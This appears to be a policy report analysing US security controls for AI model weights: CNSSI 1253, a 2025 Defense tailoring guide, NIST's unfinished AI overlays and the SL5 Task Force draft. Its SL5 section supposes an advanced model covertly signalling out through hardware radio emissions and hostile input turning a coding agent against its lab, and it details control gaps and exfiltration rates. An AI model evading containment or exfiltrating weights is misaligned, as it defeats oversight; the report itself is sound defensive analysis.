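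Separate rules govern the rooms where people store and process classified information, and officials must approve these rooms before use. The Department of the Air Force (2025) renewed a requirement for random quarterly inspections of people entering and leaving vaults and open storage areas that hold large amounts of classified information. Such an inspection could find a hard drive holding 2 terabytes of weights even if every electronic safeguard had failed.

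NIST has withdrawn SC-13(2), the catalogue's enhancement for NSA-approved cryptography. CNSS's value for managing encryption keys (SC-12) refers only to unclassified national security systems. The rules for classified information are in other documents. A CNSS report describes a 2015 policy on using commercial products to protect classified information and an instruction on protected distribution systems, which are cables with physical safeguards against tapping.

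### When the instruction reaches AI weights

The law does not mention model weights. Whether CNSSI 1253 applies depends on the system that holds them, as three cases show.

If an intelligence agency trains a model on classified reports, the training cluster is a national security system because of both its function and its data. It is harder to decide how to treat the finished weights when someone wants to move them elsewhere, because nobody can read through a trillion parameters and remove the classified information.

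If the officials responsible for the data decide that the weights are classified, every authorized system that stores or runs them needs classified protection and falls under the instruction. If they decide that the weights are unclassified, the instruction covers a copy on an ordinary agency server only if the server performs one of the five functions in the law. The decision is harder when the reports came from several agencies. CNSS requires ratings from all the information owners but gives no method for rating a model that combines their information.

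When an agency installs a company's unclassified model on a classified network, such as a cloud approved at Impact Level 6 (IL6), the system that runs the model is a national security system. The controls selected for that system under CNSSI 1253 therefore also protect the installed weights. CNSSI 1253 does not cover the company's original copy.

The installed copy gets much of its protection because of the other information on the system. An agency might consider the theft of a commercial model a loss mainly for the company and rate the weights moderate for confidentiality. Secret prompts and answers on the same system could still raise the system's rating to high. But the agency might then tailor its controls to stop secrets from leaking in the model's answers and pay less attention to an administrator who copies the model. A company concerned about such copying should specify in its contract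 who may export the weights.

Suppose a company trains a model on its own cluster with its own money and sells access to the public. The company is not an agency and does not run the cluster on behalf of one, so the cluster does not meet the first condition in the definition of a national security system. CNSSI 1253 therefore doesn't apply, even if the model is worth billions of dollars, a foreign state is trying to steal it, and a theft would do great damage to national security.

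The word "used" in the law creates some uncertainty. If intelligence analysts did their work through the company's ordinary public service, one could argue that an agency was using the servers for intelligence activities, which might bring the servers under CNSSI 1253. That argument would be much harder to make for a separate training cluster that the agency never accessed.

The government could bring the private model under the instruction in three ways. The first is to classify it, but Executive Order 13526, which governs most classification, allows this only for information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. Classifying the model also would not make the company a contractor, so the government would normally need an agreement with the company as well.

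A contract is the more direct way to apply CNSSI 1253 to a private company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees classified systems at many private contractors, and its manual for authorizing those systems draws on CNSSI 1253 (DCSA, 2020). A company that takes on classified work may therefore have to follow the instruction on its own systems. If the contract covers only the servers that run the model for the government, the company can keep the original weights on a system that follows none of these rules. To protect the original weights, the contract has to include the systems that store them.

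Finally, Congress could extend the definition to private systems that hold certain weights, or pass a separate law requiring the same controls. It would have to decide which models to cover, since the existing definition has no threshold for a model's capability, cost or danger. Without classification, a contract or new legislation, CNSSI 1253 can require about 530 controls and enhancements for a copy of a model in a government data centre but none for the developer's own copy.

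## The Defense Department's 2025 guide to tailoring controls for AI

CNSS lists no overlay for AI, so an agency that puts a model on one of its systems must decide for itself which controls matter most. DoD (2025) gives its own organizations some help with this in the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, version 2, released on July 14, 2025. The guide splits an AI system into the model and the infrastructure that runs it, and lists controls for each. The lists include 255 controls and enhancements but omit dual authorization for copying the weights.

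### Advice on top of binding rules

The guide is advisory, and DoD lets each organization choose the controls that are "appropriate and feasible" for its system. Its lists don't set parameter values, as an overlay would. A team that picks AC-2(12), for example, still has to decide what counts as atypical usage of an account.

The rules that the guide builds on are binding. According to DoD, a memorandum of October 16, 2023 requires Defense organizations to use the controls in CNSSI 1253 "regardless of whether they are National Security Systems or not". Suppose the Defense Department and the Agriculture Department each run the same unclassified model to answer staff questions. Agriculture would start from a NIST baseline, which lacks SC-7(10), the enhancement against exfiltration, while Defense would have to start from CNSSI 1253, which includes it. The memorandum therefore probably does more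 to protect weights than the guide does.

The memorandum also moved the department to Revision 5 of NIST's catalogue, which NIST had published three years earlier. Berman (2023), writing for a training firm, had expected the change as early as April 2023, with tens of thousands of authorization packages still to be converted.

The guide covers any AI system that a Defense organization uses or operates, including those that contractors run for it. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though DoD wants their owners to use it in annual control reviews. The same lists apply to a small image classifier and a trillion-parameter language model. They are also the same for classified and unclassified systems, except that DoD refers readers to existing policies for the most tightly held intelligence.

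An earlier Defense overlay for AI was "vague about what to look for", according to Federal News Network's *DoD CIO developing guidance for securing AI systems, data*. Version 2 of the guide is more specific than version 1, from July 2024, mainly because it adds controls for models. But version 2 is based on the Risk Management Framework, and two months after its release the Defense Department, which had begun calling itself the Department of War, announced a new five-phase approach to managing cybersecurity risk (Department of War, 2025). CTTSO's *Cybersecurity Guidelines for Project Development*, which uses the department's new name, still cites the old instructions as requiring systems to be assessed and authorized before use.

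### One model's path to authorization

The infrastructure layer is the hosting environment: computing power, storage, networks and the services that manage them. It needs an authorization to operate. DoD treats the model as a component of that system, so the model gets only a cybersecurity review, known as "Assess Only", not its own authorization.

Suppose a logistics command wants to run the 2-terabyte model on its own servers:

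1. Before buying the model, the command categorizes the system and writes security requirements into the contract. DoD also recommends asking the intelligence community whether the AI system gives American forces a technical advantage. If it does, the command should follow Defense policies on critical program information and on protecting equipment against tampering.
2. The servers, storage and network go through the full Risk Management Framework.
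3. Meanwhile, the model goes through Assess Only. The team checks the integrity of its files (SI-7), reviews its code (SA-11(1)), and lists its software components. If a scan of the infrastructure finds a serious flaw, administrators fix it and the team retests the model, because the fix could affect how the model works.
4. The team adds this evidence, with a recommended categorization for the model, to the infrastructure's authorization package. An assessor reviews the package, and the authorizing official decides on the whole system. The official can refuse, or accept the remaining flaws and record them in a plan of action.
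5. The command reviews the controls at least once a year and scans the system again whenever it adds a model. A replacement model needs its own Assess Only review, but the system will typically keep its existing authorization.

This is a sensible way to handle software that changes often. A command that updates its model every month would otherwise need twelve authorizations a year. Another command that wants to use the same model can also reuse much of the evidence.

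But the Assess Only review deals mostly with whether the model could harm the system. Code reviews, scans and component lists can reveal a hidden backdoor or a vulnerable software library. They reveal much less about whether the system adequately protects the model. The infrastructure's authorization covers that protection, and it may be older than the model.

Suppose the command gets its servers authorized for a small model that anyone can download, then replaces it with the proprietary 2-terabyte one. The new model passes every scan and the servers are the same, but a foreign intelligence service now has a reason to break into them. DoD says a change in risk should lead to a new authorization, and leaves that decision to the authorizing official. It also recommends reconsidering the system's categorization at least at every reauthorization, but by evaluating the information the system outputs,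 which can be routine even when the model is well worth stealing.

Reuse makes this more important. DoD wants models kept in a secure repository where other teams can find them and adapt them to new missions. Each new mission may add a copy on different infrastructure. The evidence about the model carries over to the new host, but the old host's locks, firewalls and administrators do not. Some copies will be on field devices that an enemy could capture. Such a device may also have gone through Assess Only, in which case neither the device nor the model has its own authorization.

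### The weights themselves

DoD describes an AI model as "consisting of an algorithm and data set", which leaves out the weights. A team that took this literally could protect its code and training data but overlook the weights produced from them.

The guide mentions weights only once, in connection with disposal. When an organization retires an AI system, it has to account for the model's data, weights, test results, containers (packaged software) and web applications, as well as the infrastructure. It must also follow the NSA's manual on wiping and destroying storage devices. In the cloud, the organization destroys the encryption keys instead.

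Destroying the keys works only for copies encrypted with them, not for an unencrypted copy that a researcher exported the year before. The organization also has to know where all the keys are, but DoD lists key management (SC-12) only for development, not for deployment. CNSS requires it anyway, so the omission matters mainly to a team that uses the guide as its checklist.

### What the control lists select

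DoD sorts the controls into four phases and marks each one for the infrastructure, the model or both:

| Phase | Marked for infrastructure | Marked for models |
|---|---|---|
| Design and acquisition | 9 | 12 |
| Development | 95 | 187 |
| Deployment and use | 70 | 105 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 4 |

Many controls appear in more than one phase. Counting each control once, there are 255, nearly half as many as the roughly 530 that CNSSI 1253 selects for the high-high-low weight store, which is a lot for a list of priorities. Assess Only was supposed to spare the model a full authorization, yet the guide lists almost twice as many development controls for the model as for the infrastructure.

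Part of the reason is SA-8, which covers security engineering principles. DoD marks SA-8 and all 33 of its design principles for models, and these account for 34 of the 187 entries, or 18%. It marks none of them for infrastructure, where principles such as minimized sharing and secure failure would be much easier to apply. An engineer can simplify the software around a model, but not a trillion learned numbers. CNSS had already selected 32 of the 33 principles, so marking them gives a Defense team almost no guidance on where to start.

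DoD also marks log-on notices (AC-8) and emergency power shutoff (PE-10) for models, though a model file has no log-on screen or power switch. Because DoD expects some models to inherit controls from their infrastructure, it may intend the reviewer to confirm that the host provides these. If so, much of the model column duplicates work the infrastructure's assessors have to do anyway.

The lists are much more selective about the controls that would stop someone from copying the weights, and none includes AC-3(2), SC-7(10) or SC-49. Defense systems already get SC-7(10) from CNSSI 1253, so leaving it out does little harm, but the other two are missing from both documents. A Defense organization could therefore apply its entire CNSSI 1253 baseline and everything in the guide, and still let one administrator export the model from a store that only software separates from the rest of the network.

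The guide adds two useful safeguards that CNSS never selects. SI-20, tainting, could help the owner recognize a stolen copy. CM-5(4), dual authorization for system changes, is marked by DoD for both layers during development. Requiring two people to approve a change to the model would make it harder for one insider to plant a backdoor, but that insider could still copy the weights alone. CM-5(4) is also missing from the deployment list, so one administrator might be able to change the system once it is in use.

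That is one of several gaps in the deployment list. The list contains no audit controls, although the development list has 21. It also omits integrity checks (SI-7) and the protection of data in transit (SC-8), which matter every time a server loads the weights over a network. AC-23, the catalogue's closest match for limiting how much a customer can extract through queries, appears only for development infrastructure, before the model has any customers. CNSSI 1253 fills these gaps for a system rated high for confidentiality and integrity, but a team with little time might still follow the guide's lists as written and focus on the training cluster.

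### Following two threats to their controls

DoD took most of the threats in its guide from ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. MITRE draws on real attacks and demonstrations by security researchers, and groups the techniques by the attacker's goal, from reconnaissance to the final damage.

Two of the threats DoD lists for deployed systems directly involve stealing a model. "Full Model Access" means the attacker has the model itself, including its architecture and weights. "Extract Model" means the attacker queries a model until the answers are enough to build a working imitation. The two threats call for different defences because restricting access to the model's files does not limit queries.

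The Defense Department's 2025 guide lists 23 threats beside a single paragraph of mitigation, which calls for appropriate configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring, and cites five Defense policies. The same paragraph covers denial of service, poor configuration and junk data meant to overwhelm the system. A separate table lists 122 controls for deployment but doesn't link any of them to a threat.

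A team therefore has to match controls to threats itself. For full model access, it could choose access enforcement (AC-3), least privilege (AC-6), boundary protection (SC-7) and encryption at rest (SC-28(1)). For extraction, it could monitor accounts for unusual use (AC-2(12)) and filter the model's output (SI-15), but it would have to find data mining protection (AC-23) elsewhere. The team would learn only by doing this matching that nothing on the deployment list requires a second person to approve an export.

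DoD's list also lacks the ATLAS technique "Exfiltration via Cyber Means", which covers ordinary theft over a network. It does include "Exfiltration via Inference API", the theft of information through the interface that users query. For an intruder who wants the weights themselves, copying the file is usually more direct than querying the model.

### How SAFE-AI handles the same problem

In SAFE-AI, MITRE's own framework, Kressel and colleagues connect threats to controls much more closely. They divide a system into four elements: the environment (infrastructure and networks), the AI platform (software), the model and the data. For each of 40 threats, they explain the concern, list controls for the elements it affects, and describe the risk that would remain.

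The guide covers theft of weights under "Model exposure". Kressel and colleagues advise treating models as sensitive assets and name 15 controls, including least privilege (AC-6), separation of duties (AC-5), key management (SC-12) and tainting (SI-20). They warn that information about a model can still leak through academic papers or normal use. A team can check its defences against these 15 controls in an afternoon, but would need longer for 122 unconnected controls.

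Kressel and colleagues call for strict access controls "especially to prevent data exfiltration", but their list omits both boundary protection (SC-7) and system monitoring (SI-4). They assign SC-7 only to data poisoning, where it would keep out bad data, and don't consider using it to stop the weights from leaving. The related ATLAS technique they give for model exposure is exfiltration through the query interface. They don't list "Full ML Model Access" or "Exfiltration via Cyber Means" as a related technique for any of the 40 threats.

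One reason may be the setting the guide was written for. Several of its examples involve document processing and federal tax information, where a forged form or a leaked tax record is a more immediate concern than a stolen model.

SAFE-AI contains 100 controls, of which 66 are also in the Defense guide and only 36 apply to models. Kressel and colleagues' table shows that 85 are already in at least one NIST baseline, so a system that meets the High baseline would gain at most 15 new ones. SAFE-AI also adds interview questions for assessors, which are more useful than the new controls. These include how the organization limits access to model weights, how it checks that nobody has tampered with them, and how it marks models so that it can recognize a stolen copy. But the sample answer to the question about access is a sentence with a blank for the methods, so the question tests little if the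 assessor accepts whatever the organization fills in.

The two documents differ on several controls that matter for weights:

| Control | DoD | Kressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SA-8, engineering principles | SA-8 and all 33 principles, for models | SA-8 alone, for the platform |
| SC-12, key management | Infrastructure | Models |
| CM-5(4), dual authorization for changes | Both layers, in development | Absent |
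| CM-14, signed components | Absent | Environment and platform |
| PM-12, insider threat program | Absent | All four elements |
| SC-39, process isolation | Absent | Environment and platform |

On SA-8, Kressel and colleagues are more convincing, because people design the software platform but not the individual weights. The disagreement over SC-12 is harder to settle. As DoD says, the key server is part of the infrastructure. But if a reviewer considers keys only as part of the infrastructure, the model's own file may not record who can decrypt the model, which the next organization to host it will need to know.

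Neither document connects SC-7(10) to an AI threat. Kressel and colleagues reproduce a list of controls from a 2021 overlay for "high value assets" by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian agencies' systems. The overlay was not written for AI, but the list includes three controls that NIST's High baseline lacks: SC-7(10), AU-9(5) (dual authorization for audit logs) and SI-4(18) (analysis of traffic for covert exfiltration). A civilian agency that treated its weight store as a high value asset would therefore get these three safeguards, but it would still have to add AC-3(2) and SC-49 itself.

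## NIST's unfinished control overlays for AI

An overlay from NIST could settle many of these choices for every organization that uses SP 800-53. NIST began a series of overlays for AI in 2025, but by early December 2026 it had published only a concept paper and an annotated outline. The outline is for organizations that use predictive models, for example to schedule repairs or screen job applicants. The planned overlay for AI developers matters far more for protecting weights, but NIST has put it third in line.

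### From COSAiS to COSIS

NIST started the project after feedback at a workshop on AI and cybersecurity, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. On August 14, 2025, it released the concept paper for what it called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. The paper proposed five use cases:

- generative AI, such as a language model that summarizes an organization's documents
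- predictive AI, such as software that reviews résumés
- a single AI agent, which takes actions with limited human supervision
- several AI agents working together
- security controls for AI developers

The first four are for organizations that use AI, and only the last is for those that build it.

A month later, two NIST staff members presented the method in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025). They argued that AI systems need largely the same controls as other software, and that many organizations already know the catalogue. For each use case, NIST would assess the risks, choose and tailor controls, and compare them with those an organization already has. Their slides list 13 risks for generative AI, including data poisoning and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input). They do not list theft of the model file, even though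 the use case includes language models that an organization hosts itself.

NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. Instead, NIST (2026) released the annotated outline in January for discussion at a second workshop and moved the draft's target date to between April and June. It planned an overview, IR 8605, followed by four volumes of overlays covering predictive AI (8605A), generative AI (8605B), developers (8605C) and agents (8605D). It aimed to finish them all in 2027 if it had the resources.

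On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS. The executive order of September 29 required the new wording, according to NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST did not change its earlier documents. In early December, five months after the target date, the page still had only the concept paper and the outline.

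NIST published two related documents in the meantime, but neither is an SP 800-53 overlay for weights. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft, compares AI data centres with older supercomputing systems and looks for gaps in their security. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), published in October, gives frontier developers voluntary advice on AI agents that exceed their instructions.

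A third document, a new edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, may add to the delay. Each overlay entry cites attacks by their numbers in the 2025 edition, so NIST will have to revise the citations if the numbering changes. NIST (2026) released a draft of the new edition, which focuses on agents, on November 9, with comments due by December 18.

### What the outline assumes

NIST assumes that the AI system has a moderate impact rating under FIPS 199 and that the organization has already implemented the Moderate baseline. It also assumes an organization-wide security program. Assuming a baseline lets NIST list only what AI changes. NIST does not explain why it chose Moderate over High, but it says the choice is open to revision and asked reviewers to suggest alternatives.

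The outline applies to two examples: a model that uses sensor data to predict equipment failures and order maintenance, and a model that scans résumés and predicts which candidates will succeed. Either model may run on the organization's own servers or in someone else's cloud.

NIST divides a model's life into training, deployment and maintenance. During maintenance, the organization updates the model with new results, such as the repairs that machines turned out to need. NIST marks a control "continuous" if it applies in all three stages.

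NIST worked out entries for 11 controls and enhancements and named another 48 as candidates. Five of the 11 are already in the Moderate baseline, so their entries explain how to apply them to AI. The other six would be new to an organization using that baseline. An entry may contain an enhancement without its base control because NIST assumes the organization has already implemented the base control.

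### Two entries that bear on model files

Every entry follows the same template. These are the entries for AC-6 and SC-7(10), the two most relevant to copying a model:

| Field | AC-6, least privilege | SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| In the Moderate baseline? | Yes | No |
| Life-cycle stage | Continuous | Deployment and maintenance |
| Assumption | Access control may be part of an organization-wide system | Exfiltration may do less harm during training, when ordinary IT methods may prevent it |
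| Change to the control's wording | None | None |
| Parameter values | None | None |
| New explanation | Who and what should have access to the model | How stolen information helps an attacker, and what to test |

For AC-6, the least-privilege control, NIST tells organizations to identify the minimum rights that people, services, models and data pipelines need. It suggests giving each training pipeline, inference service and monitoring agent a separate identity with access only to specific data sets, model files and computers.

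The agency could therefore create three accounts. The training account reads sensor records and writes new model files. The inference account reads only the current model file. The monitoring account reads the predictions but cannot open the model file, so an intruder who takes over the monitoring tool cannot copy the model. NIST also expects access rights to change over the life cycle, so the agency could suspend the training account between updates.

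This advice is also good for a 2-terabyte language model, and it is more specific than anything in the Defense Department's tables. But NIST put it in the discussion that accompanies the control, not in the requirement, so an assessor who checks only the requirement might accept one account shared by all three services. Of the 11 entries, only the one for vulnerability scanning (RA-5) suggests a parameter value, and part of that value is "at organization-defined intervals".

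SC-7(10) looks more promising because even NIST's High baseline omits it, but here NIST is concerned mainly with what an attacker can extract by using the model. NIST suggests testing for ways to plant data that would make the model reveal more of its training data, but it does not suggest trying to smuggle out the model file. It lets each organization decide how often to test, based on how sensitive the data are and how critical the system is.

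That may be enough for the transit agency, which would lose little if someone copied its motor model. It would be a poor rule for an AI developer, because the training cluster holds many snapshots of the model, and one from the last week of training is nearly as valuable as the finished model. The developer overlay would have to extend SC-7(10) to training and add a test with a large dummy file.

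The 48 candidates include several other useful controls, such as encryption at rest (SC-28), system partitioning (SC-32) and provenance (SR-4). NIST also lists access enforcement (AC-3) and access restrictions for change (CM-5), but without their dual-authorization enhancements. The list omits hardware-enforced separation (SC-49). NIST describes the list as incomplete and has invited reviewers to propose more controls, including ones not yet in the catalogue.

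### The overlay for developers

According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, NIST plans for the developer overlay to match SP 800-53 controls to two documents it has already written for AI developers: AI 800-1, a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, and SP 800-218A, which deals directly with weights.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) wrote as SP 800-218A, extends NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for writing software with fewer vulnerabilities, to AI. It separates "recommendations", which a developer should follow, from "considerations", which the developer should think about. It gives the protection of weights its highest priority.

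NIST has not published its mapping, so the controls in this table are an illustration of what it might contain:

| Advice in SP 800-218A | Status | Closest control | In the Moderate baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only indirect access to weights | Recommendation | AC-3, AC-6 | Yes |
| Prevent all human access to weights | Consideration | AC-3, AC-6 | Yes |
| Keep weights separate from training data | Recommendation | SC-32 | No |
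| Monitor the confidentiality and integrity of weights continuously | Recommendation | SI-4, SI-7 | Yes |
| Encrypt weights | Example | SC-28(1) | Yes |
| Require multi-party authorization | Example | AC-3(2), CM-5(4) | No |
| Use air-gapped environments | Example | SC-7(28), though an air gap is stricter | No |

Indirect access would change daily work the most. AC-6 lets everyone who needs the weights file read it, but under this recommendation even researchers who need the file could work with the weights only through the cluster. Preventing all human access would go further by also excluding the storage administrator.

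Multi-party authorization is dual authorization, which none of NIST's baselines, CNSSI 1253 or the Defense guide requires for copying weights. The developer overlay could fill that gap if NIST maps multi-party authorization to AC-3(2). However, Booth and colleagues mention it only as an example of extra protection "proportionate" to the risk, alongside encryption, digital signatures and air gaps. A developer could choose encryption, skip two-person approval and still say it followed the advice.

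Booth and colleagues also recommend that developers include weight theft in their threat models and set up alerts for suspicious activity on any system that hosts weights. If a model was trained on sensitive data, they advise considering whether to limit access to people who could already see those data. Kressel and colleagues raised the same concern about retrained models.

SP 800-218A covers training, fine-tuning, evaluation and building a model into other software. Its biggest gap is that it does not cover deployment or operation, which leaves out the inference servers. Unless NIST used other material for those servers, the developer overlay would protect the weights only until the developer started using the model.

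Booth and colleagues call their advice a starting point and "not a checklist", and expect organizations to adapt it or leave parts out. An overlay could turn their advice on "multi-party authorization" into a numbered requirement that assessors can test. The overlay would still be voluntary, as NIST says all of them are.

### A moderate-impact system against a state

The moderate rating is appropriate for the transit agency but would be too low for a frontier developer, because theft of its weights by a foreign state could easily cause enough harm to warrant a high rating.

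The Moderate baseline and NIST's list of 59 AI controls both leave out four controls that the storage example relied on: AC-2(12) (monitoring for unusual account use), AU-9(2) (separate storage for audit logs), SC-7(21) (isolation of the storage system) and SR-9 (the programme against tampering).

The AI controls make up for some of the Moderate baseline's weaknesses. NIST's entry for SI-4(2) calls for automated tools that track all activity involving a deployed model, and SC-32 could separate the storage system from other machines. But a developer that relied on the Moderate baseline and all 59 AI controls would still have weaker defences against insiders and tampered hardware than one that used the High baseline.

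Starting the developer overlay from the High baseline would help, but a developer cannot tell from an impact rating whether to prepare for ten criminals or a thousand intelligence officers. NIST would therefore also need to specify which attackers the overlay should defend against.

### Proposals for separate frontier standards

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that NIST do this in a new set of voluntary standards for frontier developers. They would have NIST work with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, and define three levels based on RAND's:

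| Proposed level | Attacker's team | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, matching SL3 | About 10 experienced people | Up to $1 million |
| Level 2, matching SL4 | About 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| Level 3, matching SL5 | 1,000 people for several years | Close to $1 billion |

Banerjee and Aarne are mainly worried about tampering. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a widely used coding model, for example, could insert flaws into software across the economy. They argue that RAND's work gives developers a framework for preventing theft, but nothing comparable exists for protecting integrity. They want one standard for both so that companies do not have to reconcile competing requirements.

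Combining them makes sense because many controls serve both purposes. Two-person approval, for example, can stop an insider from copying the weights or replacing them. Banerjee and Aarne also cover deployment, which SP 800-218A leaves out. They want developers to prove which model a user is talking to and to check the weights regularly against a signed hash.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that voluntary standards would let each company choose protections that fit its risks, while giving agencies a benchmark when they buy AI. But they also say that many of the measures slow down work enough to discourage companies from adopting them, and a voluntary standard does little about that unless customers insist on it. Customers may do so. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that NIST's guidance often ends up in procurement rules and contracts.

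RAND has described several ways to put more pressure on developers, including standards that the government enforces, a federal program that authorizes developers to supply agencies, and certification by an industry group. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, calls for mandatory safeguards. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the security agencies would set hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens, and independent examiners would check that companies had the required safeguards. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, but NIST's record with the overlays suggests they would need much longer.

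A separate standard may not be necessary, because SP 800-53 allows any number of overlays. NIST could write the developer volume as three overlays, one for each of Banerjee and Aarne's levels, and developers could then use the assessment procedures that federal agencies already know. Banerjee and Aarne propose that NIST start with defenses against criminals and insiders and address the most capable states last, because some of the technology needed to stop them does not exist yet. The SL5 Task Force has instead started with those states, with a draft standard for stopping them.

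## The SL5 draft standard for isolating weights from state attackers

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an overlay on SP 800-53 for AI laboratories that want to protect their model weights from the most capable states. Unlike NIST's baselines, CNSSI 1253 and the Defense guide, it selects dual authorization (AC-3(2)) for work with model weights. It also selects SC-7(10), which aims to prevent exfiltration, and SC-49, which requires hardware-enforced separation. The overlay is a privately written, voluntary draft, and its 43 controls and enhancements are only part of what SL5 would require.

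*About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025. A small core team works with about 100 specialists from AI laboratories, government and data centre companies. The task force wants any laboratory to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't expect laboratories to operate at that level today. Constructing a shielded building or redesigning a chip takes longer than six months, so version 0.1 of the standard covers only the work that has to start years ahead.

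Version 0.1 came out in March 2026. The Task Force has since rewritten its guidance on vetting staff, but the latest edition, from June 4, is still numbered 0.1. In July, NIST (2026) held a workshop on AI data centres where Lisa Thiergart presented the overlay. Luis Cosio, another of its authors, presented AI705, a companion overlay for secure work areas. Federal agencies heard about both documents at the workshop, but it gave neither one official status.

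### The attacker and the laboratory

The Task Force plans for an attack by about 1,000 experts with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion, matching RAND's strongest class of attacker. Such a team may have techniques years ahead of published research. It can bribe or threaten an employee, get its own candidate hired, alter equipment before delivery, or pick up faint radio signals from computers.

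The Task Force mainly has in mind a laboratory that is automating its own research. The laboratory's best model writes code, plans experiments and runs them, and its users are employees. The Task Force is also wary of the model itself. It wants the hardware shielded partly because an advanced model might vary the hardware's radio emissions to send messages out of the building.

### Enclaves inside a closed network

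The SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Training, development and internal use of the protected models take place on it. It can span several sites, joined by encrypted lines.

This network contains the weight enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that reads them directly, including the servers for training, inference and research into the model's internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single facility. The SL5 Task Force allows a laboratory to have several enclaves at different sites but prohibits direct network links between them.

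For example, a researcher types a prompt at a terminal on the SL5 network, outside the enclave. An inference server inside the enclave runs the model and sends back an answer through a link that limits how fast data can leave. The researcher never has access to the weights file. Someone who took over the terminal would have to get the weights across that link and then out of a network with no outside connections.

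The Task Force uses the term "air-gapped subnetworks" loosely for the enclaves. Code has to go in and answers have to come out, so there is always a path between the weights and the wider network.

### The seven controls that do most of the work

The overlay reproduces NIST's text for each control, then adds guidance and, for some of them, parameter values. These seven bear most directly on isolating the weights:

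| Control | NIST's requirement | What the overlay adds |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two people approve the actions that the organization names | Emphasis on protected models and their keys; a cleared weight custodian must be one of the two |
| AC-4(15), unsanctioned information | Check data moving between security domains and block what policy forbids | Names poisoned training data, jailbreak attempts and other hostile input |
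| CM-7(5), authorized software | Run only software on an approved list | Only tested and signed code in enclaves; no interactive coding there |
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | Prevent exfiltration and test for it | A hardware limit on the rate at which data leaves an enclave |
| SC-7(21), isolation of components | Isolate the components that the organization names | Names the weight enclaves and the work that belongs in them |
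| PE-2(3), unescorted access | Restrict it by clearance, authorization or need | The highest private clearance, with two authorized people always present |
| PS-3, personnel screening | Screen staff before access, and again later | Five sensitivity levels, with rescreening every 13 to 18 months |

For AC-3(2), the Task Force does not fill in NIST's blank for the actions that require dual authorization. It says that a custodian must take part in dual authorization for "weight operations" but does not define the term. A laboratory could count exports as weight operations but overlook changes to the list of people who can approve them. The overlay also omits CM-5(4), which would extend dual authorization to system changes.

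The Task Force suggests a stronger way to enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key between two people. An administrator who switched off the approval software would still have only half the key. A laboratory that used split keys for every export would close the main gap in the High baseline.

CM-7(5) would change researchers' work more. Someone studying a model's internals typically runs a few lines of code, looks at the result and changes a line. In an enclave, each version would need testing and a signature before it could run. If approval took a day, a researcher who now tries twenty ideas in an afternoon would need about a month to try them one after another.

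The Task Force tries to limit this burden by placing fewer restrictions on the rest of the SL5 network, where the model's own experiments can run on confined machines with few privileges, without full human review. This should work well for experiments on small models, but it doesn't help with experiments that involve the protected weights, which have to stay in the enclave.

### Hostile data on the way in

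A closed network still needs training data, software and documents from outside. Under AC-4, everything arrives in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems, and only data that pass screening go further. AC-4(15) defines what the screening must catch. An attacker could plant text that gives the model a hidden behaviour, or instructions that make a coding agent act against the laboratory.

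The Task Force requires defences against such content but does not expect them to work fully. It says reliable detection remains an open research problem and the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Human review can't make up the difference at this scale. Take 10 billion training documents and a detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000:

10¹⁰ documents ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁶ documents for review

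At a minute per document, a full review would take one person nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. The Task Force allows a laboratory to review only a sample, which makes the task manageable but creates another way for poisoned documents to get through. Isolation limits the damage because a compromised model inside the enclave still has to get the weights out.

### The bandwidth cap

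The cap on outgoing data is the best idea in the draft, because it works even when nobody notices the theft. In *Prevent Exfiltration*, the Task Force calls for hardware that enforces a fixed maximum transfer rate, which an intruder could not raise by taking over the software. Anthropic was already using such limits, according to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, which also cites a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt.

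The Task Force sets no number and lists the right threshold among its open questions. For the 2-terabyte model, two possible caps give very different results:

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 23 days

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁴ bytes per second = 2 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 6.3 years

If the link carried one megabyte per second, an intruder who stayed hidden for a month could copy all the weights. At 10 kilobytes per second, the model would probably be obsolete before the copy was complete, and the intruder would need the whole link the entire time, leaving nothing for the laboratory's own traffic.

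The slower cap has a price. If a token takes about four bytes and a model writes 50 tokens per second, each answer in progress uses 200 bytes per second:

| Cap | Time to copy the weights | Output per day | Answers at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 86 gigabytes | 5,000 |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 864 megabytes | 50 |

For human researchers, 864 megabytes a day is plenty. Divided among 1,000 employees, it comes to about 216,000 tokens each, more than anyone could read. But 1,000 AI agents writing continuously would produce 200 kilobytes per second, so only one token in twenty could leave the enclave.

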